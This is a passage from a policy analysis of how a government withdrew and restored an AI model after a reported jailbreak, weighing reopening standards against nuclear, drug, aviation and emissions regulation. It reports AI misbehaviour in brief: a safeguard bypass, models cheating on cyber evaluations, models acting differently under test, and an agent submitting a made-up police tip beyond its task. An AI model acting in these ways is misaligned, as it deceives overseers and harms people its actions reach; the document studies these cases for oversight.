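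Anthropic sent engineers to Washington. A US official told Axios that the company wanted to show it had already resolved everything, but that CAISI and the NSA did not think its changes were good enough, which led to further changes (*How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026)). On 26 June, Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 back for a list of approved organisations, while Fable 5 stayed off (Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026)). Four days later he lifted the licence requirement for both models. Fable 5 returned worldwide from 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown. Anthropic was still negotiating wider access to Mythos 5 for its other partners, including those abroad.

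Fable 5 came back with a new classifier, which Anthropic says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. It also blocks more harmless requests, and an older model, Opus 4.8, answers those instead. Anthropic made four promises to the government as well:

- early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, so that officials can test both before release
- quick notice of significant jailbreaks
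- staff and computing power for joint research
- help in developing a common, voluntary safety standard for the industry

It is unclear whether Commerce demanded these promises or Anthropic volunteered them. *Fable's Return and Fallout* describes the new guardrails as part of an agreement with the government, and reports that some users soon complained that the model refused basic biology questions. Third Way, a think tank that wants mandatory reviews before release, objects that the administration never explained its decision or said what changes had made the model safe.

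### What Amazon's finding proved

The government had good reason to take a bypass seriously. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 is the same model with safeguards, so a reliable way around them would give those abilities to anyone with an account. Reuters, which saw the letter, reported that Lutnick feared use by military intelligence in China, Russia or other countries of concern. An official told Axios (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026) that the administration did not treat other models as national security threats because none surpassed the bar Mythos had set.

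Anthropic replied that the finding was narrow and that the government had supplied only verbal evidence. On 12 June it said the technique had found a small number of minor, already known flaws. On 30 June it added that in one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, which made the finding look somewhat worse than it had in the first statement. But by then Anthropic had tried the same tasks on other models, and many weaker ones found the same flaws. All eight models it tested on the exploit could write the same demonstration, including Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smallest.

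A model that could help people attack power grids or banks is surely dangerous enough to qualify under Part 10. This evidence must also be new, reliable, substantial and highly probative.

The Amazon report easily counts as new under the English test if nobody had shown the technique to the people who cleared the model, and there is no sign that anyone had. It might not count as fresh in New South Wales, because it reached the White House two days after launch and a careful tester might well have found the technique the week before.

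Anthropic had said openly that narrow jailbreaks existed, and it cleared Fable 5 on that basis. An administration official complained to Axios that the company knew a jailbreak could happen. That prior knowledge weakens the case for reopening the clearance, because the assessor would have learned something new only from a gap larger than the clearance allowed for.

The evidence is reliable. Both sides accept that the technique got something past the safeguards, and Anthropic reviewed a demonstration and later built a classifier to stop the technique. Amazon's motives hardly matter, because anyone with access can rerun the technique. An English court, by contrast, has to decide whether to believe an accomplice who stands to benefit from a deal.

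The NSA reportedly concluded that Fable 5's guardrails could be removed altogether, which is a much broader claim than that one kind of request can get past them. The evidence for it is thin. The public knows of the conclusion only through unnamed people, and the agency had about a day to reach it. The agency has published no test, so nobody outside can tell whether it removed the guardrails itself, extended Amazon's technique to more dangerous tasks, or only agreed with Amazon.

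**Substantial.** Anthropic describes the evidence as a few known flaws and one piece of exploit code. If that is right, it is the kind of relatively minor evidence Parliament meant to rule out. The company also said that nobody had shown it a jailbreak that led to actual harm, but this should count for little, because it would be foolish to make a safety regulator wait for harm. If the NSA did remove the guardrails, its evidence would be substantial even if no one had yet been hurt.

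Part 10 requires the new evidence to be **highly probative** on the issues that were in dispute. The issue in Fable 5's clearance was whether the safeguards would keep Mythos-level hacking away from the public. Evidence that Fable 5 performed a task Haiku 4.5 can also perform does not help settle that issue, just as a DNA match does not help when the defendant admits having been at the scene.

Anthropic's comparison shows that the tasks in Amazon's report were easy, but a technique that works on an easy task may also work on a hard one. Finding out requires trying it on tasks that Mythos 5 can do and weaker models can't. Anthropic says that the reported technique exposed no such abilities, but doesn't describe how hard it looked for them. It also reports that CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If so, CAISI can hardly have thought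 that Amazon's finding destroyed the case for the original clearance. But this is Anthropic's paraphrase, and according to Axios's source CAISI also rejected the company's first repairs. Both accounts could be true if CAISI thought the safeguards were very good but still not good enough for this model.

The order against Mythos 5 is much harder to defend on this evidence. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards by design, and its clearance depended on Anthropic choosing trustworthy users. A hole in Fable 5's safeguards is not evidence about whether those users were trustworthy. Under Part 10, a prosecutor with new evidence against one of two acquitted people cannot use it to retry the other. Lutnick's letter of 26 June refers to "diversion risks" and restored the model only for named organisations, so Commerce may have had a separate worry about who was using Mythos 5, but nobody has published evidence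 to support it.

Officials also gave a reason unrelated to the evidence. They told Axios that Anthropic had failed to "honor" the executive order of 2 June, which set up voluntary government testing. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told Congress in July that companies now know there are "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the order's path. Failure to cooperate with a voluntary scheme might affect how far officials trust a company's test results, but it cannot show that a model is dangerous, and a court would ignore it under Part 10.

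### Who decided, and what Anthropic could answer

In June, nobody had the role that the Director of Public Prosecutions has under Part 10. The concern went from one chief executive to the Treasury Secretary, who does not run export controls, and reached the top of the White House by the next morning. Asking the NSA to check was sensible, and the agency was the closest thing to a gatekeeper. But it advised on a technical question, and the reports do not suggest that anyone asked it whether the finding was serious enough to justify withdrawing a model.

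Kessler confirmed that the letter had no interagency review and said the law did not require one. When a company applies for an export licence, the State, Defense and Energy departments normally review the application. So the government withdrew a product used around the world through a less demanding procedure than it uses for many ordinary exports. Kessler denied that the decision was "based on a phone call" and attributed it to the government's own evaluation of the risks. When asked who had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI. No evaluation from before the order has become public.

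The decision was not independent either. Commerce Secretary Lutnick signed the order and later decided when to lift it, on behalf of an administration that was fighting Anthropic in court over the Pentagon's designation. Sacks denied any connection with that dispute, and no document has emerged to contradict him. The Center for American Progress thinks the administration's record leaves little reason to give it the benefit of the doubt. The motive cannot be established from the public record, and this is the best argument for having an independent judge decide, because if a judge had agreed with Lutnick, few people would now be asking whether he acted out of spite.

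A court would also have had serious legal questions to consider. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Lutnick relied on a rule about military intelligence users in specified countries, including Russia and China, but applied it to every foreign national. American export law does treat releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. However, Fable 5's users receive only answers to their questions, not the model's code or weights (the learned numbers that make it work), and the export control bureau has long treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The government could reply that a rival can train its own model on enough of the answers. A company called Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, but Commerce lifted the order a week later.

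The two accounts conflict most over the right to answer. Part 10 normally lets the acquitted person see the new evidence and gives them 28 days to respond. Anthropic says it got a letter with no specific details. It believed the order was based on a report it had seen, but it had to guess. On the government's side, a source told Axios that Anthropic dismissed the problem as isolated, and that the order would "have never happened" if the company had fixed it or paused access.

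Both versions could be true. Anthropic may have refused to withdraw the model because it thought the evidence was weak, and officials may have taken the refusal to mean that the company was not taking them seriously. Either way, the demand and the order came on the same day, which left little time for a technical defence. Anthropic's best argument turned out to be the results of running the same tasks on other models, and it needed time to run them.

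Four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick on 18 June about most of these gaps (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked which technical evaluations supported the order, whether other models had the same ability, when officials first raised their concern, whether Anthropic had a chance to fix the problem, and what criteria would lead the department to lift the restriction. They wanted a reply by 26 June, and none seems to be public. Most of the argument since would have been unnecessary if Commerce had answered those questions in its original letter.

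### Would Part 10 have given a better result?

If Anthropic is right about the finding, the Part 10 test would have prevented a mistaken withdrawal. The evidence would have failed as neither substantial nor highly probative, and the application against Mythos 5 would have failed even more clearly. The shutdown cut off Fable 5's users, who number in the hundreds of millions according to Anthropic. It also left some defenders without a tool for finding flaws before attackers did, so a withdrawal meant to improve security may have reduced it.

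If the NSA's broader claim is right, the same evidence would probably have passed, but far too late. The 28 days for a response would have run until 10 July. By then Fable 5 had in fact been shut down and repaired, and had been back in use for more than a week. Under the Part 10 timetable, the model would have stayed in use until then, with hostile governments free to exploit it. Anthropic might have closed the hole in the meantime, but a developer that considers a finding minor has little reason to hurry.

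Part 10 is therefore a reasonable standard for withdrawing a model permanently, but a bad one for acting in the first few days. English law lets a judge keep a charged person in custody while prosecutors prepare their application, so the public is protected before the Court of Appeal rules. A government needs a similar interim power over AI models, and it can justify a short suspension on much weaker evidence than a lasting one.

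Officials who must act on weaker evidence can still analyse it first. The NSA reportedly formed its view within about a day. In that time, officials could also have tried the technique on GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, tried it on Fable 5 with harder tasks, and sent Anthropic the results in writing. If the weaker models had matched everything Fable 5 did, H would have been close to zero and there would have been no case for suspension. If Fable 5 had done something that otherwise only Mythos 5 could do, officials would have had good reason to suspend Fable 5 that evening, without suspending Mythos 5.

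Anthropic now proposes something similar for the whole industry. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, it is drafting a scale that scores a jailbreak on four questions: how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it enables, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. The first question is the right one, but Anthropic had just relied on it in its own defence, so a government would be unwise to let developers do the scoring.

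The comparison with other models also becomes less reassuring as the field advances. Anthropic warned that withdrawing models over narrow jailbreaks would "essentially halt" new releases across the industry. That overstates the officials' stated aim, since they said they were worried only about models at the level of Mythos or above. But more than one company now sells models that powerful, and OpenAI itself rated Astra as Critical for cybersecurity in September. If every leading model can help with a serious attack, each developer can truthfully say that its own model adds little, so the comparison would clear them all.

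## How nuclear, drug and aviation regulators reopen approvals

The officials who withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had to improvise with export law, but regulators of reactors, medicines and aircraft have for decades had procedures for reopening approvals. American nuclear law comes closest to English double jeopardy law, since it makes some approvals final and lists the exceptions. Drug and aviation law protect approvals much less.

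### Certified reactor designs

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can certify a reactor design before anyone builds it, so that power companies can use it at several sites without arguing about its safety each time. eCFR's *Finality of standard design certifications*, the government's online text of section 52.63 of the nuclear regulations, bars the commission from changing a certification on its own initiative or at anyone's request. The exception is a change that the commission finds, in a public rulemaking, to do at least one of these things:

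- bring the design into line with the regulations in force when the commission certified it
- secure adequate protection of public health and safety, or of national security
- remove an unnecessary burden while maintaining protection
- supply design details that inspectors need to verify
- correct a material error in the certification
- make plants substantially safer, more reliable or more secure, by enough to justify the cost
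- make plants more standardised

The commission can reopen a certification on these grounds far more easily than a prosecutor can reopen an acquittal under Part 10. A material error is enough, and the commission can try any number of times.

The rule mainly protects designs against a change of standard. The commission can always hold a design to the regulations in force when it was certified, but it cannot reopen the design merely because it later adopted a stricter regulation. It must show that the stricter standard meets one of the listed grounds and, unless adequate protection is at stake, consider the cost to existing plants. An AI developer could reasonably ask for the same protection against an official who rewrites a safety test after seeing the scores.

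Certification also binds the public. When the commission licenses a plant that uses the design, it must treat the questions it settled when it certified the design as resolved, so opponents normally can't argue them again at the plant's licensing hearing.

### New requirements for licensed plants

Section 50.109, on "backfitting", gives similar protection to plants that already have a licence. A backfit is a change to a plant, or to how its owner runs it, that results from a new rule or a new reading of an old one. Under eCFR's *Backfitting*, the NRC must normally show in a written analysis that the change would substantially increase protection and that the increase justifies the cost. Relevant factors include the cost of downtime, workers' exposure to radiation, and the effect on safety of making the plant more complicated. In its guidance, the NRC defends this formal review as bringing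 discipline and predictability.

The cost test does not apply if the plant is breaking its licence or the rules, or if a change is necessary for adequate protection. In the second case the commission must order the change, whatever it costs. Cost can matter only in choosing between adequate fixes, and the owner ordinarily makes that choice.

The commission can also redefine what level of protection is adequate, which creates a large loophole in the rule. A government that copied the rule for AI could raise the required level of safety at any time and avoid the cost test. The main check is that, under NRC guidance, anyone invoking an exception must document the purpose of the change and the basis for the exception. If the danger requires immediate action, they can write the document after issuing the order. Commerce Secretary Lutnick could have met that requirement in June by writing a few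 pages the following week.

The commission has used the adequate protection standard to act on plants that had not changed. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, it revised its view of who might attack a reactor, and in February 2002 it ordered every operating plant to tighten security. In March 2012, a year after the Fukushima disaster, it ordered plants to prepare to keep their fuel cool through a long loss of power. The 2002 orders are the nearest nuclear equivalent to restricting a model over a new jailbreak, because the commission acted on new knowledge about attackers.

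The Trump administration wants to make nuclear approvals harder to change. The NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, a rule proposed in July 2026, explains that a 2025 executive order directed the commission to set "stringent thresholds" for demanding design changes once construction has begun. The proposed rule would remove standardisation from the grounds for changing a certified design, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* (2026). The final version was expected in December, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC shares more on reactor licensing proposed rule at virtual Q&A* (2026). A second proposal would change how the commission sets new requirements for existing plants (gHale, *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*, 2026), so the backfitting rule may soon change too.

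The July proposal's change to site permits would suit AI well. The commission can approve a site before anyone applies to build there, and the permit now lasts up to 20 years. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reports that the permit would no longer expire, but that findings based on information that goes stale, such as population and earthquake data, would lose their finality after 20 years unless the holder updated them. The findings in a model's clearance also age at different speeds. The model's score on a virology test may stay accurate for as long as the model exists, while a finding that its safeguards resist known attacks may be out of date in months.

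### Periodic reviews in Britain

Britain relies on scheduled reviews instead. A standard condition in every nuclear site licence requires the operator to review its safety case periodically and systematically. In practice operators carry out a full review about every ten years, whether or not there is new evidence. They compare the plant with modern standards as well as those it originally had to meet, and make whatever improvements are reasonably practicable.

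Some faults cannot wait ten years, so a safety case can also set limits that apply in the meantime. At Hunterston B in Scotland, the limit in 2018 was 350 cracks in a reactor's graphite core. The operator, EDF, found about 370 in Reactor 3. The reactor stayed shut until August 2020, when the regulator accepted a new safety case and allowed about six months of operation. Because the limit was a number, EDF could argue that a higher one would be safe but could not dispute that it had exceeded the existing one. The conditions that AI developers must state under Measure 7.2 of the EU Code would work similarly if they contained numbers.

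### Withdrawing a drug

Under section 355(e) of title 21 of the US Code, the health secretary "shall" withdraw a drug's approval on any of several grounds, after giving the company notice and the opportunity for a hearing. In practice, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does this.

The simplest ground for withdrawing approval is that experience or scientific data show a drug to be unsafe. Another is that new evidence, judged together with the evidence the FDA had at approval, leaves the drug "not shown to be safe". Under this second ground, the FDA can act without proving that the drug harms people, provided the company's evidence no longer establishes safety. Similarly, the EU Code requires an AI developer to redo its assessment once its justification has been materially undermined. The new evidence about a drug can include results from test methods that did not exist when the FDA approved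 it.

The FDA can also withdraw a drug's approval if new information and the original evidence together no longer provide substantial evidence that the drug works. Separately, it can withdraw approval if the application contains an untrue statement of a material fact, even if the drug turns out to be safe and effective.

Scottish courts, unlike English ones, judge old and new evidence together when deciding whether to reopen an acquittal. This approach makes sense for drugs, because a modest new finding may be decisive against a drug that barely passed its original clinical trial but matter very little for one with overwhelming evidence behind it. Such a finding may also be decisive against an AI model with a narrow safety margin.

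The US health secretary can suspend a drug's approval immediately if there is an "imminent hazard to the public health", but must then hold an expedited hearing. Congress forbade the secretary to delegate this decision, much as Parliament required the Director of Public Prosecutions to consent personally. Secretaries have hardly ever used the power. In 1977 Joseph Califano used it against phenformin, a diabetes drug that could cause a fatal build-up of lactic acid, but he gave patients up to 90 days to switch to other treatments.

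**Tavneos** is a capsule for a rare disease in which the immune system attacks blood vessels. The FDA approved it on 7 October 2021, according to PolicyRisk's *FDA Yanks Drug Approval* (2026). In the published results of the main trial, 65.7% of patients on Tavneos were in sustained remission after a year, compared with 54.9% of those on a steroid.

More than three years after the approval, the FDA received information that led its drug centre to conclude that those results were false. According to the centre, staff who knew which patients were taking Tavneos had manipulated the results to make the drug look effective. The original analysis had not shown that the drug was effective, and the company had not disclosed that analysis. Fierce Pharma's *FDA turns up heat on Amgen, proposing to rescind approval of Tavneos* reports that in early 2026 the FDA asked Amgen, which now owns the drug's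 developer, to take Tavneos off the market, and that Amgen refused.

In April the centre formally proposed withdrawal. Its letter to the company, published by the FDA, cites both the lack of substantial evidence that the drug works and the untrue statements in the application. The notice quoted in Lachman Consultants' *FDA proposes to withdraw approval of Tavneos NDA* (2026) calls the omissions and untrue statements "material to the review". This link to the original decision stops the agency from withdrawing a drug over a trivial paperwork mistake.

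The centre was also increasingly worried about safety. Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA weighs pulling Amgen drug* reports that the FDA had linked 76 cases of liver injury, some of them fatal, to Tavneos since its launch. The label already listed liver damage as a serious risk, but Global Genes, a rare disease charity, notes that the deaths and a condition that destroys the bile ducts were a new and more alarming signal.

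In its official notice, the FDA (2026) offered Amgen a hearing. On 23 July Amgen (2026) asked the agency either to rule in its favour without a hearing or to hold one before any withdrawal. The FDA commissioner decides whether to hold the hearing and whether to withdraw the drug, which can stay on sale in the meantime. No decision seems to be public as of early December 2026. If the drug centre is right, patients are still taking a drug that nobody has validly shown to work.

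In October 2020, the FDA's drug centre proposed withdrawing Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, after a large trial found no benefit. The FDA didn't withdraw it until April 2023, two and a half years later, even though Makena had a provisional type of approval that is supposed to be easier to withdraw.

### Grounding the Boeing 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves an aircraft design by issuing a type certificate, which it seldom cancels. When it learns of a fault, it normally issues an airworthiness directive, a binding order to inspect, repair or restrict the aircraft. To issue one under part 39 of the aviation regulations, the FAA must find that an unsafe condition exists and is likely to exist or develop in other products of the same design. It usually invites public comments first, but it can skip this step in an emergency. Unlike Part 10 applications,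 directives are routine, and the FAA issues hundreds a year.

The FAA certified the 737 MAX in March 2017. The aircraft had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled, and Boeing compensated with software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. Late in development, Boeing expanded MCAS to act at low speed and move the tail much further, based on the reading of a single sensor. In a 2021 agreement with American prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for pilot training requirements about this expansion. The group left MCAS out of its report, and pilots' manuals did not explain it. Prosecutors charged one of the pilots, and a jury acquitted him.

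On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor reading triggered MCAS on a Lion Air 737 MAX flying from Jakarta, and the plane crashed, killing 189 people. Nine days later, the FAA issued an emergency directive telling pilots how to respond. An internal FAA analysis that December estimated that, without a fix, the MAX could have about 15 fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime. The FAA still let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed and killed 157 people.

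China grounded the aircraft the next day, and European regulators followed a day later. The FAA, which had certified the aircraft, was one of the last to ground it. On 12 March it said it had no basis for a grounding, and it ordered one on 13 March after satellite data and wreckage pointed to similarities between the two crashes. The FAA was waiting for evidence of a common cause, which is reasonable to require before redesigning an aircraft but too much to require before stopping flights for a few days.

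The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX lasted 20 months. In August 2020, the FAA published its proposed conditions for a return to service and invited comments. The final version, in November, required the flight-control software, MCAS, to compare two sensors, act only once each time it detected a problem, and never overpower the pilot. Airlines also had to change some wiring, test each aircraft in flight and train pilots in a simulator. European regulators did their own review and didn't clear the aircraft until January 2021. Anyone could read the FAA's conditions and object to them, which was not the case with the conditions for Fable 5's return.

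### Volkswagen's emissions software

Repeating a test is useless if the product can detect it and behave differently while being tested. Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars used signals such as steering, speed and air pressure to detect the standard laboratory test, and fully ran the emissions controls only during the test. On the road, the cars produced up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. The cheating began with the 2009 models, and the cars continued to pass the laboratory test.

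Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the gap by driving cars fitted with portable equipment on ordinary roads, and published the results in May 2014. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled cars for a supposed repair, but the cars still failed on the road. Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015, after regulators refused to approve its 2016 diesels until the company explained the failures.

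An Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) approval covers only cars that match the description in the application. Volkswagen's application left out the software that made its cars behave differently under test, so the EPA reasoned that its approval had never covered the cars Volkswagen sold. The agency therefore did not need to reopen its approvals. Owners could still drive the cars legally, and a 2016 settlement required Volkswagen to offer to buy back or repair nearly half a million of them. AI testers face a similar problem with models that behave differently under test.

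### What would carry over to AI

The regimes differ most in what a regulator can do before it has settled the facts:

| Regime | Trigger | Standard of proof | Decision-maker | Interim power | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear plants | Danger, a breach, or a worthwhile improvement | Necessary for compliance or adequate protection, or a substantial gain that justifies its cost | NRC | An immediate order, with written reasons afterwards | A year from Fukushima to new orders |
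| British nuclear plants | A date, or a limit in the safety case | The operator must show that the plant is still safe | The operator, subject to the regulator | The plant stays shut | More than two years at Hunterston B |
| US drugs | New evidence, or an untrue statement | Safety or effectiveness no longer shown, or a material falsehood | FDA | The secretary can suspend approval for an imminent hazard | Two and a half years for Makena, from proposal to withdrawal |
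| US aircraft | A fault | An unsafe condition likely in other aircraft of that design | FAA | An emergency directive or grounding | Three days from the second crash to the grounding, then 20 months |
| US car emissions | Failed road tests | The car does not match its approved description | EPA, with the courts | Refusal to approve new models | 16 months from the published road tests to the EPA's notice |

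A rule of finality with exceptions can therefore work in safety regulation, but the American nuclear version protects approvals mainly against stricter standards and costly improvements, and a serious danger overrides that protection whatever the cost. None of these regimes limits the regulator to one attempt to reopen an approval or requires evidence as strong as Part 10 does.

The timetables are the hardest part to copy. A design certification under the NRC's newest rules lasts 40 years, according to eCFR's *Duration of certification*, so a two-year rulemaking still leaves decades in which its result matters. By contrast, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra eight weeks after the public launch of GPT-5.6. A hearing as slow as Makena's would probably end after most customers had moved to another model, so the only decision that mattered would be whether to restrict the model at the start.

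The nuclear cost test also assumes that changes are expensive. A backfit can require cutting into concrete and shutting down a power station, whereas an AI developer can add a safeguard for all its users overnight. The main drawback may be that the new safeguard blocks some harmless requests. A regulator should therefore be able to demand a better safeguard on much weaker evidence than it would need to order work on a reactor. Such a demand does not help with a model whose weights anyone can download, because the regulator cannot have every copy recalled.

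Attackers search for the weakest point in a model's safeguards, which makes them different from reactor hazards such as earthquakes and metal fatigue. Nuclear security also has to deal with attackers, but few people can attack a reactor, whereas attacking a model takes only an account.

Drug and aviation regulators also learn much from visible harm. Doctors report injured patients, and a crash leaves wreckage and flight recorders. Someone who uses a model to break into a hospital network will not report the model's part in it, and the hospital may never find out that a model was used. A long record without reported harm is therefore much weaker evidence of safety for a model than for a drug or an aircraft.

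## What would count as new and compelling evidence about a model

An assessor could apply the English test of new and compelling evidence to a model's clearance, but "new" and "compelling" need different definitions there. Investigators can't repeat a murder to observe it, but anyone with access to a model can test it again.

### New to the assessor, or impossible to find earlier

Applied to a model, the English rule would count as new any evidence that the assessor did not consider at clearance. The New South Wales rule would exclude evidence that a careful assessor could have obtained by then.

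The stricter New South Wales rule would reward a developer for testing its own model carelessly, as strict finality would, even though it seems to encourage good testing. Suppose a developer skips a cheap test that would have shown that its model helps people make nerve agents. If an outsider ran that test a month after release, the rule would exclude the result because the developer could have run the test itself.

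Evidence should count as "new" if the assessor did not consider it at clearance. This definition does not itself reward careful testing, so a regulator should consider diligence when deciding on penalties.

The English rule also gives officials an incentive to withhold a damaging result until after the release, when it gives them more leverage. Officials who do this should have to admit it publicly, but the delay does not justify leaving a dangerous model in use.

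The assessor has to keep a dated list of the evidence it considered. The list should not include logs that nobody opened. Without the list, a developer can claim that it knew about a fault all along and had allowed for it.

A DNA test on a stored blood sample is new evidence even though the sample is old, and so is a new experiment on an old test log. A changed opinion about the same results is not new evidence, so outsiders who merely think that a developer misjudged its results should not be able to force a reopening. The developer should still correct its own misjudgements, as the EU's Code requires.

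### Where the evidence might come from

Most new evidence about an unchanged model will come from one of five sources:

| Source | Is it new? | Why it may not be compelling |
|---|---|---|
| An incident in use | Almost always | One event does not show how often the fault occurs |
| Stronger testing of the same model | Yes | The clearance may already assume the ability it reveals |
| A better evaluation method | Once someone has used it on this model | It may measure something the clearance did not depend on |
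| A newly found jailbreak | If it goes beyond the weaknesses the clearance allowed for | It may unlock only minor help |
| A flaw in the original test | Yes, if the assessor did not know of it | It removes evidence of safety without showing danger |

An incident can reveal a fault that no tester thought to look for. *Safe, as They See It* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a case in which Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing example tasks and carrying them out on random web pages. On a page about an unsolved killing, it found a police tip form and submitted a made-up sighting. Its instructions ruled out logging in and making purchases, but nobody had thought to mention forms. A spam filter caught the tip before any investigator saw it. The incident proves that the fault exists, and the obvious next step is to test how common it is.

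Stronger testing usually means giving the model more time, computing power or attempts. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) showed in mid-2026 that raising the limit on an agent's computing power during a test changes how capable the agent appears. A low score under a tight limit is therefore weak evidence of safety, because a determined attacker may use far more computing power than the tester did.

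In February 2026, AISI published an automated way to generate universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. This technique could matter to many clearances at once. If an assessor had cleared a model on the assumption that experts would need months to find a universal jailbreak, that assumption would fail as soon as someone got the technique to work on that model.

A flaw in the original test can make a model look either safer or more dangerous than it is. In July, AISI reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Cheating can inflate a score, so a corrected test might show that a model is less capable of hacking than the assessor thought, but the assessor would also have learned that the model cheats.

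### Reliable, substantial and highly probative

Evidence about a model is reliable if someone other than the person who found it can reproduce it from saved logs. The logs should identify the exact version of the model, the prompts, the tools it could use, which safeguards were on, and how many attempts failed. Models often answer the same prompt differently, so reproducing a result means getting it at a similar rate over many attempts. A jailbreak that worked once in 10,000 tries may be genuine, but a screenshot of the one success would mislead an assessor about how often it works.

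An assessor can restart the model from a saved point and see whether it does the same thing again, but cannot rerun a whole incident. The model's own explanation is much weaker evidence than this test, even when it sounds like a confession. English judges rejected Miell's confession because it contained untruths, and a model's explanation of its own reasons can be wrong without being a lie.

Whether evidence is substantial depends on how bad the harm would be and how often it would happen. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* puts the threshold for severe harm at losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties in a single incident. It also borrows two considerations from car safety: how often people meet the dangerous situation, and whether anyone can step in once it arises. A model that gives wrong train times in one answer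 out of ten is a nuisance, but one that gives out a working recipe for a pathogen even once in 100,000 answers could be a catastrophe, because nobody can take the recipe back.

Evidence is highly probative if it bears on a claim that justified the clearance. Impressive results most often fail this test. On 1 December 2026, AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* reported on Zero Energy, a new simulated company network whose designers had reviewed its security and had not planted any way in. GPT-6 Astra, which had been in public use for three months, broke in. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation, had found no successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

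The Zero Energy result is new, but OpenAI had already placed Astra at the Critical level for cybersecurity, so its clearance assumed that the model could do this sort of thing. If OpenAI had cleared Astra as incapable of such attacks, the same result would have destroyed the case for release. OpenAI wrote that its safeguards had to cover both malicious use and unauthorised actions by the model itself. AISI turned the cyber safeguards off for its test, so the result provides little evidence about whether they work.

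Assessors need to know which claims a clearance depends on, including claims about the model's surroundings. Brinsa argues that if an agent thought to be contained can in fact reach the internet, its approval should be reopened even if the model has not changed. That seems right, because the approval relied partly on the false claim that the agent was contained.

An assessor can judge how strongly evidence bears on a claim by comparing how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true with how likely it would be if the claim were false. Two of the people who reviewed DeepMind's safety case tried this. They found it valuable because it made them look at the evidence from different angles, but they did not find its outputs directly useful. Real evidence rarely comes with exact probabilities, so the arithmetic is most helpful for checking whether an assessor's instincts are badly wrong.

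### A worked example

Suppose a developer clears a model on the basis that it gives harmful help in at most 0.1% of risky requests. For simplicity, assume the true rate is either an acceptable 0.1% or an unacceptable 5%. The clearance test found no failures in 100 runs. After release, someone runs another 100 requests of the same kind and finds three failures.

At a failure rate of 0.1%, the chance of 100 clean runs is 0.999^100, or about 90%. At 5% it is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. The clean result is therefore about 153 times as likely if the model is acceptable. For the second test, the chance of exactly three failures in 100 is 161,700 × r³ × (1 − r)^97, where r is the failure rate and 161,700 is the number of ways to choose which three runs fail.

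| Result | Chance if the rate is 0.1% | Chance if the rate is 5% | Ratio, unacceptable to acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| No failures in 100 runs | 90.5% | 0.59% | 1 to 153 |
| Three failures in 100 runs | 0.015% | 14.0% | 951 to 1 |
| Both | 0.013% | 0.083% | About 6 to 1 |

The runs are independent, so multiplying the two ratios gives a combined ratio of about 6 to 1 in favour of the unacceptable rate.

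The assessor must also estimate how likely the model was to be unacceptable before either test, because the factor of 6.2 does not by itself make the model six times as likely to be unacceptable as acceptable. If experience with similar models suggests a 1% chance, or odds of 1 to 99, multiplying by 6.2 gives odds of 6.2 to 99, and 6.2 ÷ (6.2 + 99) is about 6%. A starting chance of 10% would give about 41%, so the assessor must justify the starting estimate separately.

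The choice between English and Scottish law makes a large difference here. An assessor who judged the new test on its own, as in England, would multiply odds of 1 to 99 by 951 and conclude that the model was 91% likely to be unacceptable. Judging both tests together, as in Scotland, gives a probability of 6%.

The Scottish approach is correct if both tests sampled the same kind of request. But if the first test used single questions and the second used long conversations, for example, the first test's clean result is almost no evidence about long conversations, and 91% is closer to the truth. 91% is also closer if the clearance test turns out to have been faulty. Throwing out that test by itself raises the probability of a bad model only to the original 1%, but it also removes the main reason to doubt the three failures.

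A more serious weakness of the example is that neither rate fits the results well. Three failures in 200 runs is 1.5%, and a true rate of 1.5% would make the results about 200 times more likely than a rate of 0.1%. If 1.5% is also unacceptable, the case against the clearance is much stronger than the 6% figure implies. An assessor should therefore set the highest acceptable rate before testing and consider every rate above it.

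Whether a 6% chance that the model has the fault is enough to reopen the clearance depends, as with a suspension, on the cost of acting and the harm it could prevent. Suppose a fresh assessment costs $1 million and would catch the fault if there is one. If the model handles refunds and a 5% failure rate would cost its users $5 million, reopening prevents an expected loss of $300,000 (6% × $5 million), which is less than the assessment costs, so the clearance should stand. If the failures would help attackers do $1 billion of damage to hospitals, the expected loss is $60 million, and the assessor should reopen at once. Reopening breaks even at a 20% chance of the fault in the first case and 0.1% in the second.

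The required probability should therefore fall as the possible harm rises, rather than being the same for every model. Withdrawing a model should require a higher standard of proof than reopening its clearance, because withdrawal burdens its users more.

The assessor should first run another 100 requests rather than argue about what the 6% means. Few courts have such an easy way to settle a doubt: the figure falls to about 0.04% if all the new requests are clean and rises to 98% if three more fail.

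### When other models can do the same

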